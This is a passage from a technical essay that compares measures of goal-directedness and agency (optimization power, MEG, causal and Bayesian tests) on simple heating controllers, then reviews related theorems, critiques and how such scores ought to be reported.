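with the result limited to two degrees of heating or cooling. At step 1 the target is 1, because the window will cool the room by two degrees more than the heater can make up, so the rule heats by one degree. At step 2 it asks for three degrees of heating and gets two. The errors are 1, −1 and 0, as for the planner, although the rule compares no alternatives. Engineers call this feedforward, and a heating system with an outdoor thermometer uses it when it raises the boiler's output before the house has cooled.

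The trial therefore tests whether a controller uses information about the future, but not whether it searches. It also favours controllers that act on forecasts, which is only right if the forecasts are good. If the window stays shut despite the forecast, the planner preheats the room and then heats it at full power. Its errors are 1, 3, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 11, while the full-gain controller's sum is 0. The forecast has to be correct at least 38 percent of the time for acting on it to lower the expected sum.

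Announcing more disturbances at once would make the trial harder to pass without planning. If the error and each disturbance can take nine values, a table that covers two forecasts needs 729 entries and one that covers ten needs about 31 billion, while a planner only needs a longer horizon. A controller that handles ten arbitrary forecasts well with little storage must be calculating its answers, but the calculation could still be a short formula like the one above.

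### Changing what the heater does

Kenton and colleagues ask how the controller would behave if its actions had different effects, which observation alone can't reveal. They object to the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues because it uses only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour suits a goal by accident. They also point out that a system with only a few possible behaviours already has a very short description, and describing it in terms of a goal can't make that any shorter. The thermostat's knife edge is an example.

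Their own test distinguishes a variable's value from its mechanism, the rule that produces the value. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended 75 percent of the time, and there is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right, so choosing right gives it a 70 percent chance of getting the cheese. If somebody moves the cheese to the left once without the mouse knowing, the mouse still chooses right. If the cheese is usually on the left from then on and the mouse learns this over many trials, it starts choosing left. Only the second change affects a mechanism, and only the mouse's response to that change counts as evidence of agency.

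For a heating controller, the procedure would run as follows:

1. List the variables, for instance the heater's action, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort.
2. Change one mechanism, such as the effect of the heater on the temperature, and give the controller a chance to learn about the change.
3. Check whether the controller's rule changes while all the other mechanisms stay the same.
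4. Disconnect the temperature from everything it affects and repeat the experiment. If the controller still adapts to changes in how its actions affect temperature, temperature is a goal in itself. If it stops adapting, temperature was only a means to something else, such as comfort.

The planner and the full-gain controller both fail this test when the planner's model does not change, but their results differ if the planner receives a corrected model. In the table, each starts with an error of 2. The table also includes a full-gain controller with the outer loop from the disturbance trials, which can swap heating and cooling.

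| Controller | Heater reversed | Heater twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-gain, or planner with a fixed model | 4, 6, 8 and so on | −2, 2, −2 and so on |
| Full-gain with the outer loop | 4, 6, 4, 2, 0 | −2, 2, −2 and so on |
| Planner with a corrected model | 0 | 0 |

The controller with the outer loop adapts to a reversed heater without planning, so adaptation doesn't prove that a controller searches either. But this controller adapts only to the change its designer foresaw, while the planner can adapt to any change its model can describe.

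The result depends on who corrects the model. The planner adapts if it learns the correction from its own readings. If an engineer types the correction in, the engineer is arguably part of the system that adapts, much as Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't.

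### Reading a controller's memory as beliefs

Another approach is to open the controller and ask what its internal states could mean. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out conditions under which an observer may treat those states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the true state of the world. The observer chooses such a problem, with a reward for each combination of state and action, and assigns to every internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden facts. The interpretation has to pass two tests:

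- After each new reading, the controller must move to an internal state whose probabilities are those that Bayes' rule gives.
- In each internal state, the controller must take the best action for the probabilities and rewards that the observer has chosen.

One of their examples is a machine whose only internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which an observer can interpret as the probability that a hidden variable is 1. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. This is the best policy for a decision problem that researchers had solved decades earlier.

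The PI controller with both gains equal to 1 passes the same tests in a room without power limits. Suppose the load at each step is equally likely to stay the same, rise by one or fall by one. The controller's action is minus the sum of the present error x and the accumulated error S, so

next error = x − (x + S) + load = load − S

Adding this error to S gives a new accumulated error equal to the load that has just acted. An observer can therefore interpret S as the belief that the next load will be S − 1, S or S + 1, with equal probability, even though the controller has no explicit term for the load. The new reading updates this belief as Bayes' rule requires, and cancelling x + S is the best action for minimising squared error.

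This method still doesn't separate the planner from the full-gain proportional controller. If an observer records one internal state per reading, each machine stores only the present error, so both have the same interpretation. The planner's five predictions exist only between the reading and the action. To find them, an observer has to examine the machine in finer detail, for instance by reading its program.

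Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily true. A planner whose model is wrong about the heater can still pass, since its actions are the best ones according to that model. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the system came to exist. Their conditions also exclude any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, as most real controllers would.

McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs without examining the system's internals. Their observer looks for a combination of environment and goal for which the system's behaviour would be optimal, where the goal is for some success to happen at least once. Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of having already succeeded but can't find out whether it has. If one action can bring success only after an earlier success, and another only after a failure, the system should choose the second, because a further success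 adds nothing. Its behaviour then fits the belief that it has certainly failed, although the evidence suggests it has succeeded.

Many such interpretations fit the same system, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation may help identify the more useful ones. For example, a limit on memory would rule out the table with 31 billion entries but not u = −x.

### Whether good control requires a model

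The contrast between planning and reacting would matter less if every good controller had to contain a model of what it controls, as Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the title of their paper suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* points out that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem shows only that a regulator which makes outcomes as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule. Conant and Ashby call that rule a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system, but it could assign the same action to every state. A heater that stays off is a perfect regulator of a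 room that always returns to its setpoint unaided, and by this standard it is also a model of the room.

The internal model principle, a later result from control theory, is narrower but has more content. If a controller completely cancels a certain class of disturbances, then under suitable assumptions it must contain a mechanism that can generate them. With a constant load, for instance, the error at the setpoint is zero whatever the size of the load, so the action that cancels the load must come from a stored value, such as the PI controller's accumulated error. Cancelling a load that alternates between 1 and −1 would require a stored value that changes sign at every step, which integral action can't provide.

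Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version of the principle:

- The source of the disturbances runs by itself, and the controller can't influence it.
- From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller no longer depends on its readings.
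- Each state of the disturbance source then corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

The PI controller with both gains equal to 1 meets all four assumptions if the load is constant and the heater has no power limit. It reaches the setpoint within two steps, after which the accumulated error stays equal to the load. Baltieri and colleagues call the third assumption quite strong, because a controller with a noisy sensor and a target range has to keep reacting to stay within it. They find the fourth hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the room and the controller itself, but not that it models the disturbances alone.

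To have a "model" in their sense, the controller only has to behave like a simplified version of the other system, with an outside analyst matching the states of the two. They prove that a controller with such a model can also be interpreted as having beliefs, though very simple ones that its readings never change. The settled PI controller fits this description, since its error reading stays at zero and gives it no new information.

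*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* drops these assumptions and changes the claim. It proves that a controller can keep a system within a good set of states exactly when an observer can interpret the controller as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them consistently and always believing that its goal is met. For each internal state of the controller, the observer takes the belief to be the list of states of the surroundings that can occur together with that internal state during successful control.

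The result covers every good regulator, but some of the beliefs are trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. Similarly, a heater that stays off counts as a good regulator if the room starts within one degree of the setpoint and nothing disturbs it. Its permanent belief is that the room is within one degree. At the other extreme, the paper describes a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. The paper does not yet offer a way to separate the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest.

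Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about more capable systems that can pursue many different goals on request. They prove that anyone who can query such a system can reconstruct how its environment works by repeatedly offering it two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. A competent system picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal which outcomes are more probable, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities. If a transition happens half the time and the system is perfect at goals with 51 stages, the reconstructed probability is wrong by at most 0.1, and with 201 stages by at most 0.05.

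In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the system failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that can't observe everything and to less general ones, which only need to choose between two alternatives.

None of this applies to an ordinary thermostat, which has one kind of goal and can't be told to pursue a sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that a system that pursues only the immediate results of its next action needs no model, since its choices may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Their theorem doesn't show that a system uses its model to plan. The reconstruction uses only the system's choices, so an enormous lookup table that made the same choices would contain the same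 model.

### The case for and against counting planning

Some definitions of goal-directedness require planning. Kenton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo's list of properties, which includes planning, self-awareness, coherence and flexibility. *Risks from Learned Optimization* likewise requires an optimizer to search internally. The practical argument for requiring planning is that two controllers with identical records can behave very differently later. If the household starts paying for energy at the price of 1.5 used in the Bayesian test, someone can add that price to the planner's cost function, and the planner immediately switches to the half-gain rule. The owner of the full-gain controller has to work out a new rule first. Knowing that a controller plans therefore helps predict what it will do after its goal or its model changes.

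The main argument against giving a lower score to a table of a planner's stored answers is that the table produces the same actions as the planner. The room is just as warm, and the controller resists the same disturbances. It would be odd if the system stopped pursuing a goal when an engineer replaced its processor with a memory chip. The search also still took place, on the engineer's computer before installation. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

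Requiring a search also admits some poor controllers, such as the planner with a reversed heater and an outdated model, and excludes systems that achieve a great deal without planning. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from direct interaction with it. Their theorem challenges this for systems that handle many long-term goals, but not for a thermostat.

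The argument from prediction is the best reason to care about planning, but it is an argument for flexibility, which an analyst can test directly by announcing disturbances, altering the heater or changing the goal. If a table of stored answers passed every such test, its lack of a search would make no practical difference. But no analyst can run every test, so finding a search and an editable cost function inside a controller is useful evidence about how it would do on the others, even though it can't raise the score for behaviour already recorded.

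## The rankings side by side and how to report them

The table lists the main scores for the test room. The first three columns of scores come from single steps without a disturbance. Higher is better for every score except squared error under load, where lower is better.

| Controller | Optimization power (bits) | Agent over device (nats) | MEG (bits) | Squared error, load of 1 | Trials passed, of 12 | Frozen-controller test (nats) |
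|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.32 | 6.4 | 2.32 | 1 | 6 | No finite score |
| PI | – | – | – | 0 | 6 | 3.47 |
| Half-gain proportional | 1.22 | −20.2 | 0.66 | 4 | 8 | 6.93 |
| Relay | 1.39 | −16.4 | 0.44 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Heater off | 1.00 | −22.6 | 0.19 | No limit | 2 | 0 |
| Random action | 0.88 | – | 0 | – | – | – |

The PI controller has no single-step scores because it takes the same action as the planner on its first reading. The last column shows the effect of nudging the starting temperature, measured after ten steps in a room without rounding. The relay's score of 0 applies away from its switching point. A proportional controller with a gain of 1 would have the same scores as the planner.

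The planner comes first in every column without a lasting disturbance to the room. The PI controller comes first under a constant load because its accumulated error keeps the cooling on. The half-gain controller passes the most trials because its weak response works well with a faulty thermometer and a delayed heater. The relay and the half-gain controller have the least settled order, as each ranks above the other in three columns.

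### Why the relay and the half-gain controller trade places

Over the five starting errors, the relay's final errors have sizes 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 degrees, and the half-gain controller's have sizes 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the five results match. For the other two, the relay has errors of 0 and 2 degrees, while the half-gain controller has two errors of 1 degree.

The ranking of the two controllers therefore depends on how a measure scores that exchange, if it scores final errors one at a time. Optimization power ranks the relay higher, with 2.32 + 0.40 = 2.72 bits for its pair against 1.88 for the half-gain controller's, because a perfect result is so unlikely by default. Squared error reverses the order, since the relay's pair totals 4 and the other totals 2. MEG gives the same order as squared error because, with this goal, its score depends on the controller only through its average squared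 error. If the analyst used absolute error instead, the two controllers would tie at an average of 0.8 degrees.

The disagreement is about whether the second degree of error matters more than the first. In a living room it probably does, because few people notice one degree. In a laboratory process that works only at the exact temperature, a one-degree error is a failure, so the relay's two perfect results are worth more.

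Because optimization power gives extra weight to occasional perfect results, it can also rank random action above doing nothing. If the test room never starts at the setpoint, random action scores 0.90 bits and the switched-off heater scores 0.76, although random action has the larger mean squared error.

The relay leads on the agent-or-device test for another reason. The test counts exact matches with the best action, and the error model of Orseau and colleagues treats all other actions as equally likely mistakes. When the room is two degrees too warm, the half-gain controller cools it by one degree instead of two, and the test treats this the same as heating it by two. MEG distinguishes the two mistakes. At the value of β that best fits the half-gain controller, cooling by one degree is more than a thousand times as likely as heating by two.

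Under a constant load, the relay scores slightly higher than the half-gain controller because its swings take the temperature through the setpoint once every four steps, while the half-gain controller holds it two degrees away. Neither keeps the temperature within one degree of the setpoint, so both fail the load trials. The half-gain controller does better on the full list of trials because of the other disturbances, since the relay can't settle within one degree even in an undisturbed room.

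On the frozen-controller test, the relay scores zero because a very small change in temperature doesn't change its action. The half-gain controller scores 6.93 nats, but only in a version without rounding. With whole-degree power levels and a continuous thermometer, the half-gain controller and the planner also score zero, except at the temperatures where their actions jump. The gap between the relay and the half-gain controller in that column is therefore due as much to smooth versus stepped heating as to their different rules.

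### Choices that change the order

Each row in the next table changes one of the analyst's choices and leaves the controllers' rules alone.

| Choice | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default, for optimization power | Compare with random action from the same start | Half-gain 1.29 bits, relay 1.22: order reversed |
| Power levels, for MEG | List two for the relay instead of five | Relay rises from 0.44 to 0.80 bits, above half-gain's 0.66 |
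| Starting errors, for MEG | Never start at the setpoint | Relay 0.98 bits, half-gain 0.60: order reversed |
| Candidate goals, for agent or device | Add versions with an energy price | Half-gain rises from −20.2 to 5.7 nats and ties with the planner |
| Candidate goals, for agent or device | Add versions with an energy bonus | Relay rises from −16.4 to 3.7 nats |
| Subject of the goal, for MEG | Allow any goal for the action and none for the temperature | Heater off 2.32 bits, relay 1.35, half-gain 0.95, planner 0 |
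| Disturbance list | Give loads half the total weight | Planner rises from 50 to 70 percent, half-gain falls from 67 to 40 |
| Quantity nudged, in the frozen-controller test | Nudge the load instead of the temperature | PI comes first with 5.08 nats, ahead of the planner's 2.30 |

The energy price causes the largest finite change in odds, moving the half-gain controller from about 600 million to one against being an agent to about 300 to one in favour. Scoring goals for the action alone changes the ranking most, reversing the order of the four deterministic controllers.

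A change of default can also make the planner's score infinite. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several proposed measures, one reader argues that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, the reader points out, so the same achievement earns different scores in different places. This is a strong objection to treating the number of bits as a property of the controller. It is weaker against the test-room ranking, because the planner comes first under every default tried.

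The most robust ordering places the planner above the relay. When the goal concerns only the room's temperature, no choice in the table puts the relay ahead, although a goal that is too easy can make them tie. Reweighting the twelve trials can't reverse this order either, because the planner passes every trial that the relay passes.

The planner ranks above the half-gain controller in the undisturbed room but not on the disturbance list. If the analyst gives sensor faults most of the weight, the planner ranks below even a heater that stays off, because a faulty thermometer affects the planner's actions but not the heater's.

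### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that results like these are unavoidable, because any measurement of agency depends on the observer's choices about the system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and what counts as adaptation. They call a set of these four choices a reference frame.

For the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as a separate object. For the source of action, they describe a wrecking ball knocking over a wall. The wall isn't usefully described as acting, because the energy came from elsewhere, but to find the source in general, an observer has to choose which causes and effects to include in the model. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change.

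The scores are consistent with the main claim. The relay counts as a device under one list of goals and as an agent under another, and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either list. The scores also suggest that a measurement frame needs to specify more than four choices, because the starting errors and the disturbance weights can each reverse a ranking, and neither fits easily under any of the four.

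A relative measurement can still be exact. Anyone who uses the same room, goal and default will get 1.39 bits for the relay. Speed is relative too, and people measure it without difficulty once they agree on a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that several choices are possible. An engineer can read the number of power levels from a wiring diagram, take the energy price from a tariff and estimate the weight of loads from weather records. The engineer still has to decide that these facts are relevant, so they don't determine the frame, but they make some frames much easier to defend than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive power as one possible principle.

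### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their arguments use the mouse-and-cheese example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

In one case the grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. In their black-hole case, every move leads to the same place, and they think whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the analyst models its influence on the outcome.

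Both cases have counterparts in the test room. If the goal is to reach ten degrees above the setpoint in one step, every controller fails, as in the grid without cheese. The four-degree goal, which every controller meets, corresponds to the black hole. In both cases optimization power and MEG are zero for every controller. The agent-or-device test, with that goal as its only candidate, classifies every deterministic controller as a device by 24 nats after 20 steps.

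So aimless behaviour doesn't score as goal pursuit on these measures here. For MEG, this holds whatever influence the analyst thinks the mouse has, because a goal that makes every action equally good always scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that technical problems of this kind could easily be addressed.

The thermostat with a loose wire scores zero on MEG but 0.76 bits on optimization power. Every controller gets 0.76 bits with the wire loose, because some starts turn out well by chance.

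Their objection about granularity is more serious. When a mouse wants cheese, it is unclear whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether legally owning the cheese would be enough.

The measures can sometimes show which of two goals better describes a controller. The squared-error goal predicts the planner's behavior better than the goal of finishing within one degree, by 2.32 bits to 0.97. For the half-gain controller, the looser goal predicts better, by 0.97 bits to 0.66. But no score from the undisturbed room can distinguish the goal of a room at 20 °C from the goal of a thermometer that reads 20 °C, because the sensor is always right. The faulty-sensor trial distinguishes them and shows that the planner is better described as regulating the reading. An analyst who hadn't thought of that trial would have missed the difference, and trials that nobody has thought of yet could reveal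 others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This problem is manageable for simple controllers. Suppose a second planner, with its own heater-cooler and a setpoint two degrees higher, shares the test room, and each planner ignores the other. The temperature starts at the lower setpoint and alternates between the two forever. The first planner now takes the best action only half the time, so its score falls although its rule is unchanged. An analyst can still calculate the score, because the second planner follows a fixed rule and can be treated as part of the room. The difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard describe arises when each agent reasons about the other's reasoning, which these controllers don't do.

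The tables support Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. An observer who has fixed the model can still be wrong about how well it fits, so this conclusion doesn't make the scores a matter of taste. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

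### Responses in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have directly rebutted either paper. The closest to a reply is a study by Arghal and colleagues, who cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms of behavioural measures and respond by also looking inside the system. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text versions of small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change how well the model moved. They then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map of the maze and parts of multi-step plans, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this information.

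This lets an observer judge a move by what the system represents as well as by what is true. For example, the planner with a reversed heater does badly in the real room but acts correctly by its own model. Arghal and colleagues still had to choose the goal and what to probe for, so their method adds evidence but still depends on a frame.

Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that internal evidence would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used another program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can implement the same goal. The two results are compatible because Arghal and colleagues read one model's activity as it ran, rather than comparing the raw weights of many models.

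Another response is to give up on a single ranking. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a theory of agency in living things that separates goal-directedness from autonomy, agency and open-endedness. They suggest a profile of several signatures and arrange systems in a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. This suits the test room, where the planner ranks above the relay for temperature goals, but the relay and the half-gain controller can't be ranked until somebody says which errors matter.

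### What to report with a score

A score needs baselines because its zero point is rarely obvious. The half-gain controller's optimization power of 1.22 bits is less impressive next to the 1.00 bits that a switched-off heater scores. Random action is another useful baseline because it shows the score achieved by chance.

Testing a controller wired backwards shows whether a measure distinguishes success from failure. The backwards relay gets only 0.13 bits of optimization power, but its MEG score is 2.12 bits without a sign and −2.12 with one. It scores −1.7 on the scale of Everitt and colleagues, which adjusts for a system's abilities. A score above 1 on that scale means the analyst has underestimated what the system can do. For example, the planner would score 1.18 if an analyst wrongly believed it could sense only whether the room was above the setpoint.

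A bit on one measure also isn't interchangeable with a bit on another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses John Wentworth's proposal for converting utilities into bits, and finds that the extra bits are just the extra utility relabelled. Under that proposal, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would increase the half-gain controller's lead over the relay from 0.4 to 1.3 bits.

A report of a score should therefore state:

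1. the boundary of the controller, what it can read, the actions available to it and the time step;
2. the goal as a formula, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the behaviour;
3. the starting conditions, the length of the run, and any disturbances with their weights;
4. what the measure compares the controller with, such as a default distribution, a list of device rules or frozen actions;
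5. the scores of a heater that stays off, random action and the same controller wired backwards, with the same settings;
6. the score under at least one other reasonable version of the choice most likely to change the ranking.

Even with all this, a single score doesn't justify the following conclusions:

- **The controller plans.** A planner and a reactive rule that take the same actions get the same score.
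- **The controller has no goal.** A low score may only mean that the analyst left out the variable it regulates.
- **The controller will do as well elsewhere.** A different load, sensor or starting temperature can change both its score and its rank.
- **One good or bad result shows its quality.** The best poker player can lose a game through bad luck, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out, and the relay sometimes reaches the exact setpoint.
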